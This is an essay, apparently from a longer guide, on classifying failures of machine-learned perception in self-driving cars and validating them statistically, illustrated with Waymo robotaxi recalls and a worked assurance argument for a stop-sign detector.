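One of these requirements is that the car must update its map at least once every 24 hours, or stop driving in full autonomous mode until it has a new map or has verified an old one. If a car updates its map at 8 p.m. and a road crew closes a lane at 9 p.m., the car can meet the requirement for the next 23 hours while using a map that is wrong.

The car has not changed, and its specification may have been adequate at release. ISO's definition of an insufficiency of specification doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake, so it can cover a specification that has become inadequate because conditions on the road changed. If the detector doesn't recognise the cones, that is a performance insufficiency. If the crew reported the closure in advance but a programming mistake kept it off the map, the cause is a systematic fault in the map service.

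Tests before release can show how the car behaves when the map doesn't match the road, but they can't cover every future layout. For layouts they don't cover, the manufacturer needs evidence from operation, such as how long a change takes to reach the map and how often cars enter closed lanes in the meantime. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must have a way to respond to unacceptable risks found on the road, and a modified AI system needs approval again before it returns to service.

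### A recall for a "defect"

In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into construction zones. Waymo described the incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In April, six cars in Phoenix passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles.

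Waymo says its cars may enter construction zones at speed because they wrongly give priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" because they fail to recognise the zone. Failing to recognise a construction zone is a performance insufficiency. Giving priority to the wrong hazard is an insufficiency of specification if the designers intended that order, and a systematic fault if it came from a programming error. Waymo's report doesn't separate the 13 events by cause and leaves the field for the cause blank. The remedy covers both possibilities by improving recognition, changing the priorities and slowing the car when it may be in a construction zone.

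An ISO 26262 assessor would want to know which cause applied to which event. US law doesn't require that distinction, because its definition of a defect covers a vehicle's performance as well as its construction, components and materials. NHTSA (2026) filed the recall by component, under self-driving software. Waymo reported the defect in 100% of vehicles, which makes sense for shared software but would be very unusual for a random hardware fault.

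Other recalls involve different kinds of failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the robotaxi company Zoox reports that its software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, which looks like a performance insufficiency. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detects a possibly impassable flooded lane and slows down but may not stop, so the fault is in its response rather than its perception.

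A Waymo recall involving school buses shows why the cause still matters to the manufacturer. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out, but drove on because their software treated them as blocking the bus. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, and Waymo doesn't describe the new prediction method as faulty in itself. The problem arose from the combination and is best described as an insufficiency of specification, because nobody had made waiting for the stop arm take precedence over clearing the way.

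Waymo treated the problem much like a coding fault. Its engineers identified the behaviour, changed the software, validated the change and had updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that a year later NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked, because "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. The later incidents may have other causes, which NHTSA is trying to identify. If they do, correcting one identified cause was not enough to show that the cars pass stopped school buses rarely enough, which requires measuring how often they do so.

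The problem with construction zones also recurred. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California had barred Waymo's cars from freeways the week before. Waymo attributed the new recall to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy.

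### A working rule and its limits

These cases support classifying each cause of a failure rather than the failure itself. If an undamaged car with the same software would have handled the situation, a hardware fault contributed, and the manufacturer needs to know the hardware's failure rate and the share of those failures that its safety mechanisms detect or control. If someone can state what the code, data or procedure should have been and can test that a correction works, the cause is a systematic fault and developers must correct it. They should treat the remaining errors as functional insufficiencies and compare their measured rate with an acceptance criterion. Specification gaps need both treatments, because developers can close the gaps they know about but have to search for the rest.

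The rule works best after something has gone wrong. Before release, it doesn't help with a stop arm that nobody has heard of. It also treats causes one at a time, so engineers who follow it could collect good evidence about cracks and about condensation and still miss the danger of having both. The measured rate is of little use against an attacker.

A carmaker that buys a closed language model may be unable to apply the rule. It can't examine the training data to learn why the model failed to stop, and it depends on the AI company to correct the model. It also can't rely on a measured error rate for vague commands, because nobody has decided which responses count as errors.

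## What testing can show about a performance insufficiency

An acceptance criterion for a car usually limits injuries per hour, while a test of a stop-sign detector measures how many signs it misses. ISO 21448 links the two through a validation target, a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". Engineers can set this target for injuries, dangerous behaviour of the car or a triggering condition, depending on which is practical to test.

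### From injuries to missed signs

Annex C.2 of ISO 21448, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* reports it, splits the tolerable rate of harm A_H into four factors, much like the formula in BMW's framework:

A_H = R_HB × P_E × P_C × P_S

R_HB is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. P_E is the probability that the car is then in a scenario where the behaviour can do harm, P_C is the probability that nobody averts the accident, and P_S is the probability that the accident has the severity in question.

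Suppose the criterion allows 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour from running stop signs. Suppose also that cross traffic is close enough for a collision in 10% of cases, nobody reacts in time in half of those, and one collision in five causes a serious injury. The car may then run a stop sign at most 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If it meets two stop signs per hour, it may run at most one in two million.

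*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* finds three weaknesses in ISO's example. The notation leaves out some of the conditions the probabilities depend on. The formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can cause the same injury and must together stay within the limit for that injury. It also treats the last three factors as known from field data, but they can depend on the car itself. For instance, a route planner that prefers side streets changes how often the car meets cross traffic.

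The limit can also come from accident statistics. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through ISO's example of an emergency-braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The limit for needless braking is the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers in a country cover 600 billion kilometres a year and cause 300,000 such collisions, the system may brake needlessly at most once every 2 million kilometres. This limit is cautious because most needless braking does not end in a collision, but it ignores the rear-end collisions that the system cannot prevent.

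### Burton's acceptance condition

For the learned component itself, Burton gives a general condition in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. The component has to fulfil a guarantee G whenever its input satisfies certain assumptions A. For the stop-sign detector, A could be that a sign is within 80 metres and at least half visible, and G that the detector reports it. Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so Burton requires it for a large enough share of the admissible inputs, weighted by how probable each one is:

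[Σ P(i) over inputs i that satisfy A and G] / [Σ P(i) over inputs i that satisfy A] ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability that the car encounters input i in its operational design domain, and AC is the lowest tolerable probability of a correct response. Weighting by P(i) makes a failure on a common kind of image count more than one on a rare kind.

Nobody can calculate the left side, because nobody knows P. It would take complete knowledge of how often every combination of sign, weather, light, dirt and parked vans occurs wherever the car will drive, including next year. Most combinations are so rare that no recording contains them. Burton therefore substitutes a measured failure rate:

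λ = (test inputs that satisfy A but not G) / (test inputs that satisfy A)

The condition becomes 1 − λ > AC. Here λ is a share of inputs, unlike the λ of a memory chip, which is the number of failures per hour. Each test input counts equally, so testers have to choose inputs in roughly the proportions the car will encounter. The lower the tolerable λ, the more precisely they have to estimate it.

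### Showing that a failure is rare

If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, after a test without failures:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The same rule applies to hours of driving. To show a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, a manufacturer needs 3/10⁻⁸, or 300 million, hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years. Showing that the rate of running stop signs is below 10⁻⁶ per hour takes 3 million hours, which the same fleet could drive in about four months. Testing for the behaviour instead of for injuries cuts the required hours by a factor of 100, but this reduction depends on the accuracy of the three probabilities used to derive the limit. One failure during the test raises the requirement from 3 million hours to about 4.7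 million.

ISO's example uses the Poisson distribution, which assumes that failures are independent and that their expected number grows in proportion to the distance driven. Neither assumption holds during a wet week. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the tests must use the same version of the software as the claim. A developer who retrains the detector after 2 million hours therefore can't complete the test by driving the remaining million with the new weights.

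### Ten missed frames in a row

As with interrupted braking, long runs of missed detections matter more than single ones. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses lead to a crash.

Suppose a detector misses a sign in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the sign in ten consecutive frames is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector finds a given sign in every frame or in none, the probability is 5%. The two probabilities differ by a factor of about 500 billion, although the miss rate per frame is the same.

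Even partial correlation between misses matters. Suppose heavy rain falls during one approach in ten, and the detector misses half the frames in those approaches and none in the others. It still misses 5% of all frames. Even if the misses within each rainy approach are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. That is a billion times the probability if every frame had an independent 5% chance of being missed.

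*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains why misses persist. Whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings, such as how faded a sign is, and these features change little between frames.

*The missing link* (2021) limits dangerous sequences, as MoSAFE does, and adds a "linking expression", which bounds their probability in terms of error patterns in single frames. The expression can differ between conditions, since rain may cause longer runs of errors than darkness does. Testers can do without the expression by counting whole approaches to a sign, but each approach is then one trial, however many frames it contains. If the car recognises the sign in time on all of 1,000 approaches, the testers have shown only that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of approaches, even if they collected 100 frames on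 each one, or 100,000 images in total.

### A few rainy images among thousands

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images of stop signs, of which 100 show rain. The detector misses 10 signs in the dry images and 40 in the rainy ones. Its measured failure rate is 0.5%, so it would pass a test that requires 99% of signs to be detected, but it misses 40% of the signs in rain. In a city where one sign in ten appears in rain, the overall miss rate would be about 4.1%, eight times the measured rate.

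With only five rainy images, the testers might not notice anything, because a detector that misses 40% of signs in rain has an 8% chance of finding all five. Collecting more rainy images solves this problem but distorts the average in the other direction. A test set that is half rainy would give a miss rate of about 20%. The testers need a separate miss rate p_c for each condition c, and then an average weighted by the share π_c of signs that the car meets in that condition:

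p = Σ π_c p_c

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show the effect with real images. They trained the detector YOLOv12 on the driving dataset BDD100K and counted how many of the people in the dataset's 10,000 validation images the detector found.

| Condition | People found | People missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
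| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

The overall figure describes clear days well but fog badly. The figure for fog is very uncertain. If the 22 people count as independent trials, the true share could be between about 8% and 45%.

Herd and colleagues' method keeps a separate estimate for each situation and weights it by how often the situation occurs. If the car estimates only an 80% chance that it is raining, the method counts a missed person as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. The weighted estimate for people was again 65%, but with 21 times as much uncertainty on the method's own scale, because it includes the uncertainty about rare situations and about how often they occur. An engineer can also tell from the result whether to improve the detector, if the estimate is low with little uncertainty, or to collect more data, if the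 uncertainty is high.

### Hardware failures and missed signs in one fault tree

Engineers have to convert a hardware failure rate and a detector's miss rate to the same quantity before adding them, such as the rate at which the car runs stop signs. The hardware rate is per hour, while the miss rate is per frame, has no unit of time and changes with the scene. Suppose the hardware's remaining dangerous faults occur at 5 FIT, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The car meets two stop signs per hour and, with intact hardware, fails to stop at one in two million, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. Either event is enough to make the car run a stop sign, so a fault tree joins them with an "or", and the rates add up to about 1.005 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The detector accounts for nearly all of this, but the hardware still has to meet its own metrics under ISO 26262.

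Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses such a tree to derive the requirement for a neural network that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The system warns the pilots when they approach a sign. Since the pilots also watch for the signs, a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a tolerable rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai takes the network's share of this budget, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, from an earlier safety analysis. A flight includes two such signs on average, so the analysis halves this share to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each taxi operation.

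The fault tree has one basic event for random hardware failures and another for insufficient performance of the learned component. This departs from aviation practice, which assigns probabilities only to hardware failures. Pai justifies the departure by arguing that the images vary, even though the network is deterministic. The tree excludes errors in conventional software.

The aircraft's speed, its brakes and the pilots' reaction time leave the network 12 images in which to find a sign. The software after the network confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12, so 7 misses suppress the warning. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the warning fails with probability:

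P(no warning) = Σ C(12, m) pᵐ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, for m from 7 to 12

C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. The result reaches the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten could be good enough for a system that is allowed to fail in at most one taxi operation in 5,000.

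Pai acknowledges that the images of one approach are not independent. He uses the formula only to set the requirements and says that testers must verify them with realistic, correlated images. He also argues that the requirements meet the budget by construction, because random behaviour lies between that of a perfect network and one that is always wrong. This is hard to accept for the requirement on single images, because if the misses are fully correlated, a network with a miss rate of 0.1 suppresses the warning in 10% of operations, which is 500 times the budget.

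Testers therefore also have to check the budget on whole approaches. By the rule of 3/n, this takes about 15,000 approaches without a missing warning. For the single-image requirement, Pai calculates that at least 26,393 images are needed to keep the measured miss rate within 0.012 of the true one with 99.9% probability. The calculation assumes that the images are independent, so they would have to come from roughly as many separate approaches.

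### Does a target met in one condition hold in another?

A detector that meets its performance target in clear weather may fall short of it in rain. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (October 2026), Patel and Jung tested this for networks that find cars in lidar data. Their target concerns false detections, which can make a car brake for something that isn't there.

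Each detector combines four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. A detection counts as uncertain if the networks give different positions for a car or low confidence that one is there. The system rejects detections above an uncertainty threshold and passes the rest to the planning software. The target limits the share of wrong detections among those passed on, averaged over frames.

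Patel and Jung first chose a threshold on data from one condition, using the statistical procedure Learn then Test. The procedure keeps the share of wrong detections within the limit with a probability of at least 95%, but only for data like those used to choose the threshold. They then applied the same threshold in a second condition and calculated a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. The target held if the whole interval was within the limit and failed if the whole interval was above it. Otherwise, the test was inconclusive.

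The researchers compared near cars with distant ones, clear weather with rain, and two public datasets with each other. The KITTI data had 3,769 frames from 45 drives, and the nuScenes data had 6,019 frames from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Only 24 of those scenes showed rain in daylight. Before computing any results, the researchers set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and exploratory limits of 5% and 10%.

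Treating each frame as an independent trial gave a definite answer in 168 of 240 tests. At the 1% limit, the target failed on all five random divisions of the data only when a threshold moved from nuScenes to KITTI. At the 10% limit, it also failed on at least four of the five divisions, for at least one of the two uncertainty measures, when a threshold moved from near to distant cars or from clear weather to rain. In one of the rain tests, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%.

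AUROC, a common quality score, did not reveal the change seen in rain. It measures how well the uncertainty separates correct detections from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain, so the separation had not weakened. But 42% of detections were wrong in rain, compared with 33% in clear weather, and the wrong ones were spread differently over the frames. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so the study does not prove that the rain caused the change.

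Some thresholds met the 1% limit in the new condition, but they rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. A low rate of false detections doesn't make a planner safer if it receives no data about most of the cars. Patel and Jung therefore want a second target that limits missed objects.

Frames from one scene show the same cars and road, so the independent unit should be the whole recorded sequence. On that basis, only 5 of the 240 tests were conclusive, all of them favourable and at the 10% limit. For the 1% limit, the researchers would need at least 299 sequences per condition to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, with no wrong detections among those passed on. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences. The study therefore does not establish whether the 1% limit is met in rain. A manufacturer would have to record several hundred separate rainy drives to find out.

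The percentages apply only to these detectors. The nuScenes networks had completed about half of their planned training, and their combined detections matched only 40% of the labelled cars. But the minimum number of sequences depends only on the limit and the confidence level, so it would be the same for a better detector.

### Objections to purely statistical evidence

The most familiar objection to relying on testing is the amount required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites the older finding that some systems must be so reliable that no feasible period of failure-free operation could demonstrate it alone. The paper proposes conservative Bayesian inference, which combines the test results with what engineers had reason to believe beforehand and makes cautious assumptions about anything they did not specify.

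A simplified calculation shows the benefit and the danger of using prior beliefs. Suppose engineers consider only two failure rates possible, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ per hour, and equally likely. After 3 million hours without a failure, a hundredth of the 300 million hours otherwise needed, they can be 95% confident in the lower rate. If they add 10⁻⁷ as a third, equally likely possibility, the same test leaves them only 55% confident. The higher confidence depended on ruling out this middle value in advance.

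According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, the Bayesian method should make the amount of testing feasible where confidence is already fairly high. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) cautions that, for the most demanding requirements, the other evidence would have to justify very strong prior beliefs. It is not obvious what could justify such beliefs for a stop-sign detector. The method can, however, handle dependent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that consecutive failures increase the further testing needed for the same confidence.

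Betschinske and colleagues assessed other approaches from the literature for reducing test driving. Several were promising, but all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 that suggests about as much test driving for level 3 systems as for current level 2 systems, which a driver has to supervise. Deriving the level 3 distance in the same way as the level 2 distance would give an infeasible figure. A manufacturer that follows the draft's suggestion therefore needs evidence besides test driving to support its claim.

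Estimating the miss rate separately for each condition can reveal dangers that an average would hide, but this is practical only when there are few conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness and a dirty lens, make 1,024 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each combination would take about 306,000 independent approaches without a miss, many of them in combinations that hardly ever occur. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping the situations hierarchically, which reduces the data needed but requires assumptions about which conditions affect the detector in similar ways.

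More data and finer categories do not help with a condition that nobody thought of. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall estimate ignores such conditions. The estimate also weights old and new observations equally, so years of good results could hide a drop in performance after a country redesigns its signs.

Burton says that even when tests have met their targets, it still takes a "leap of faith" to conclude that the system will be safe enough on the road. He wants to shorten that leap by also investigating what causes errors and how they are distributed. If developers know that the detector fails mainly on signs with water running down them, they can test that case directly instead of waiting for it to turn up. But he thinks developers still need statistical estimates of the remaining failures.

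## The assurance argument for each category, worked through for a stop-sign detector

Good test results cover only part of what a manufacturer has to justify about a stop-sign detector. The assurance argument also has to address flipped bits and coding mistakes, and the claims, evidence and usual weak points differ across the three parts.

| | Random hardware faults | Systematic faults | Functional insufficiencies |
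|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Hardware failures make the car run a stop sign less often than the limit for the ASIL | The developers worked as rigorously as the ASIL requires and corrected every fault they found | With intact hardware and correct code, the remaining missed signs keep the risk within the acceptance criterion |
| Evidence | Failure rates, diagnostic coverage, fault injection | Traceable requirements, reviews, test results, records of corrections | Data requirements, miss rates for each condition, coverage of safeguards, reports from the road |
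| Typical gap | Engineers assumed the coverage figure instead of measuring it | The tests ran on different preparation code from the car's | The test images don't represent the roads where the car will drive |

The arguments depend on each other. A measured miss rate means little unless the other two arguments show that the car runs the weights and code the developers tested.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), written for the British Standards Institution, Richard Hawkins of the University of York works through the argument about functional insufficiencies. His example assumes that somebody else has dealt with random hardware failures and with systematic faults in the execution platform (the computer and software that run the network in the car).

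That assumption leaves a small gap. The script that mirrors training images without mirroring their bounding boxes contains a coding mistake, but it runs on a developer's workstation, not on the execution platform. A manufacturer that copies this division of work has to make somebody responsible for such scripts.

### From missed signs to three requirements

In the example, pre-processing first evens out the light in the camera images, removes noise and resizes them. It can also reject an image that is too dark or shows damaged pixels, and the car can then enter a safe state. The network then draws boxes around possible signs and classifies them. The results update a database of objects, which the decision software uses to control the car. Because the database has limited space, it merges and discards objects, so a sign could also disappear after the network has detected it.

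Developers describe the permitted inputs in two ways. The semantic description is the ODD, which specifies the roads, weather and signs the car will meet. The syntactic description covers the format of the data, such as image size, resolution and the order of the colour channels.

The requirements start from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins bases this number on an analysis in line with ISO 26262, although a limit on misses by a fault-free detector fits the acceptance criteria of ISO 21448 better. If the limit were one missed sign per 1,000 miles and the car met 200 signs over that distance, it could miss one sign in 200. The engineers then decide how many frames with a detection the decision software needs for each sign, and how far away the car must be when it gets them. The result is three requirements:

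- The network detects stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it refrains from detecting one with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Whether 80 metres is enough depends on the car's speed. A car that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, can stop within that distance from about 40 miles per hour. On faster roads it would have to brake harder or detect the sign earlier. Hawkins gives no figures for the steps that lead to the 95%, so a reader can't check them. Missed frames also tend to come in runs, so the 95% doesn't determine how many signs the car misses entirely.

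The limit on false detections is looser than it looks. At ten frames per second, a 1% rate means one false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the decision software has to wait for further frames to confirm a detection. Waiting helps little if an advertising board looks like a stop sign in every frame. A careless reader could also take the original wording to permit false detections in up to 99% of frames. The third requirement exists because a sign detected in the wrong place may seem to apply to the wrong road. For example, a sign meant only for vehicles leaving a motorway could make a car on the motorway brake abruptly.

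### One score in place of three requirements

Machine-learning developers usually compare detectors by a standard score, so Hawkins translates the three requirements into a minimum mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90 for stop signs. A further requirement extends this minimum to specified levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

To calculate average precision, a program sorts all the detector's boxes by confidence and works down the list. At each point, precision P is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall r is the share of signs found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of one against the other:

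AP = ∫₀¹ P(r) dr

The mean is taken over object classes, or over stricter and looser definitions of a correct box. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled box enough, as measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Hawkins accepts that developers must justify the threshold by showing that a detector that meets it also satisfies all three requirements. Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee this. A detector that finds 92% of signs and never gives a false alarm has an average precision of 0.92, which meets the threshold, but it fails the requirement to find 95% of signs.

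Average precision can also fail to reflect false detections. Suppose a test has 1,000 frames with a stop sign and 9,000 without. The detector finds 960 of the signs, all with a confidence above 0.7, and marks a false sign in 900 of the other frames, with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7. The average precision is 0.96, because every correct box ranks above every false one. If the car accepts boxes with a confidence of 0.5 or more, it receives a false stop sign in 10% of the sign-free frames, ten times the limit.

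Position is the weakest part of the translation. Suppose the car estimates a sign's distance from the size of its box. If the box is 10% too small in height and width, the IoU is still 0.81, well above the commonly used threshold of 0.5. But the car would then estimate that a sign 80 metres away is almost 89 metres away. To keep the error within 1.2 metres at that range, the box's width has to be right to about 1.5%, which is about 0.15 pixels for a sign ten pixels wide.

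Hawkins asks developers to calculate distances from the images and show that whenever the overlap is too small to count toward the score, the position error exceeds 1.2 metres. But the argument requires the reverse, that every position error above 1.2 metres makes the overlap too small to count. Otherwise, a detector can reach 0.90 with signs in the wrong place.

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton is sceptical of such benchmark scores because they don't distinguish missed objects from false detections. Developers can still use mAP to compare models during training, but for the safety argument they should measure performance against each of the three requirements separately, at the confidence threshold the car will use.

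### Five data requirements and a German data set

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to analyse their data for dataset insufficiencies, which are shortcomings that could lead to a violation of the AI safety requirements. Developers must also identify the causes and specify countermeasures. Hawkins derives five data requirements from four properties.

| Property | Requirement | How the example checks or meets it |
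|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images represent those from the car's camera | The camera was a different one, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Relevance | All signs in the images exist on British roads | The developers remove images of signs that don't apply in Britain |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Annotators receive training, and someone checks a random sample of boxes |
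| Balance | Every sign in the British regulations has the same number of samples | The developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and use fewer speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | There are samples of each viable combination of conditions | The developers add synthetic images, because heavy rain is too rare |

The data consist of about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. Deleting the irrelevant signs satisfies the second requirement, but the data still lack British signs that Germany doesn't have. The balance requirement should reveal this problem, since the British regulations define far more than 43 signs. Merging the wildlife warnings makes the classes more even but doesn't meet that requirement as written.

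For stop signs alone, the German images are a better match, because both countries use a red octagon with the word "STOP". But British traffic drives on the left, so most signs stand on the left of the image, while in Germany most stand on the right. If the network has learned to rely on a sign's position, it may do worse in Britain. Mirroring the images would move the signs but also reverse their lettering.

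A test in Britain would be more convincing than an argument from similarity. If the detector recognised the sign in time on each of 60 independently chosen British approaches, its developers could be 95% confident that it does so on at least 95% of such approaches. The test wouldn't be enough for release, but it would reveal a serious mismatch with little effort.

The check on the camera is incomplete too. Hawkins notes that the images should reflect where the camera is mounted on the vehicle, but the example compares only performance and resolution. Salay and Czarnecki list a difference in camera angle as a fault in a training procedure.

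Completeness is the hardest requirement to meet. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. The 52,000 images cover 43 classes, so each class has about 1,200 images on average, fewer than one per combination. Some combinations, such as strong glare in dense fog, aren't viable, but many of the rest will still have no real image.

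The developers therefore generate fog with simple mathematical models, and glare and rain with generative AI. People check a random sample of the images and can judge whether the rain looks right, but the network may rely on details they don't notice. If the test images come from the same generator, a good result may only show that the detector can handle that generator's rain.

### Choosing and verifying a model

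The developers in the example take a YOLO detector with weights from the perception system of an autonomous truck and continue training it on the sign images. This takes less computing time than starting from random weights. Hawkins argues that the two vehicles encounter sufficiently similar scenes, but doesn't describe checking the truck's images against the five data requirements. A weakness in those images could carry over into the new detector.

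Training produces many candidate models. The developers test them on a held-out 20% of the images in each class and keep those that meet both the score and its extension to difficult conditions. From these they choose a Pareto-optimal model, meaning that no other candidate makes fewer errors of one kind (missed signs or false detections) without making more of the other. Suppose model A misses signs in 3% of frames and gives false detections in 0.8%, while B has 5% and 0.3%, and C has 5% and 0.9%. The developers reject C because A is better on both counts. To choose between A and B, they judge which error is more dangerous for the car and record their reasons in a log.

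Choosing the best of many candidates by their scores on the test images makes the winner look better than it is, because part of its lead is luck. A separate verification set corrects for this. In the example, people who took no part in development create this set, adding images at the extremes of each condition and combinations that domain experts consider hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

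Where real photographs of a hard case such as fog aren't available, altered copies of existing ones take their place. The originals should not come from the development data, because the network would already have been exposed to the scene under the artificial fog. Since the test set includes additional hard cases, the detector's score on it does not estimate the miss rate on the road.

The example stops at verifying the network alone. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to integrate the AI system step by step and to validate it in the encompassing system. In those later tests, they could discover that the object database discards signs or that the camera sits at the wrong height.

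### Haze and the human driver

Hawkins considers fog particularly challenging for this car's sensors. He wants verification to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The testers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images, and the selected model keeps an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

He reports no measurements of human drivers, so the result can't support the comparison. The requirement that the test is supposed to satisfy only extends the 0.90 to the listed conditions, with no reference to human drivers. A driver might recognise a stop sign at a haze level of 0.7 or already struggle at 0.4.

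The haze level is also hard to relate to real fog. Suppose 0.5 means that the image loses half its contrast everywhere. In real fog, the share of contrast t that remains depends on the distance d and the visibility V:

t ≈ e^(−3d/V)

Losing half the contrast corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away, but about 90 metres for a sign 20 metres away. A single haze setting can therefore represent light or dense fog, depending on the distance to the sign.

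The testers use DeepCert, which combines tests with formal verification, a mathematical proof that changes to the image up to a certain size cannot alter the network's answer. DeepCert was developed for networks that classify images. A stop-sign detector also has to place a box around the sign, so the manufacturer would have to explain what such a proof covers for the detector.

Researchers could compare drivers with the detector by showing both the same recordings made in real fog and noting how far away each recognises the sign. Even this test would not account for careful drivers slowing down in fog and perhaps knowing the junction.

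The haze result is more useful as an operating limit. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the encompassing system's engineers if the AI system meets its requirements for only part of the input space. If the engineers can translate a haze level of 0.5 into a visibility distance, they can restrict the function to clearer conditions, as Hawkins suggests.

### Burton's four categories of evidence

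Burton distinguishes four kinds of evidence, one of which is a score on a verification set, and expects none of them to be convincing alone. The last column shows how each applies to the stop-sign detector.

| Category | Question | Evidence for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | How often does the system fail? | Missed signs and false detections on representative images |
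| Evaluation of insufficiencies | Where and why does the model fail? | Results by weather, length of runs of misses, the haze test |
| Operation-time measures | What share of the remaining errors does the car catch? | Rejected images, comparison with a map |
| Design-time measures | What can developers change to reduce the errors? | Data requirements, choice of network, a narrower ODD |

Developers can evaluate insufficiencies partly by looking inside the network. A heat map, for example, marks the parts of an image that contributed most to an output. If it highlights a pole instead of the sign, the developers have found a likely cause of future errors. Burton warns that such methods don't necessarily measure anything that leads to a failure, so they mainly increase confidence in other results.

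The accuracy of the network's confidence is also worth testing. About 80% of boxes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A network can find most signs and still be badly overconfident, which matters if later software relies on the confidence. After training, developers can often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities.

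Burton combines the first three categories in one condition. For each property k of the model, from 1 to n, developers compare a measured result E with its validation target VT, and the share of errors that the car catches during operation, OT, with a required diagnostic coverage DC:

(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and OT₁ ≥ DC₁) and … and (Eₙ ≥ VTₙ and OTₙ ≥ DCₙ) ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ AC

As before, λ is the system's failure rate and AC the lowest tolerable probability of a correct response. The arrow stands for Burton's "leap of faith", not a calculation. If the argument isn't convincing, developers turn to design-time measures and repeat the cycle. For many applications, Burton thinks developers will have to lower their expectations, for example by allowing the function to operate in fewer situations.

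The stop-sign example is strong on design-time measures and has some evidence in the first two categories, but it is weak on operation-time measures. Hawkins mentions rejecting bad images, using parallel information channels and possibly using satellite positioning to judge whether a stop sign is likely, but does not state the coverage of any of these measures.

### Safeguards while the car is driving

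The required coverage follows from two numbers. If the detector alone fails on a share m of signs and the car may fail on at most a share a, the safeguards must catch at least:

DC = 1 − a/m

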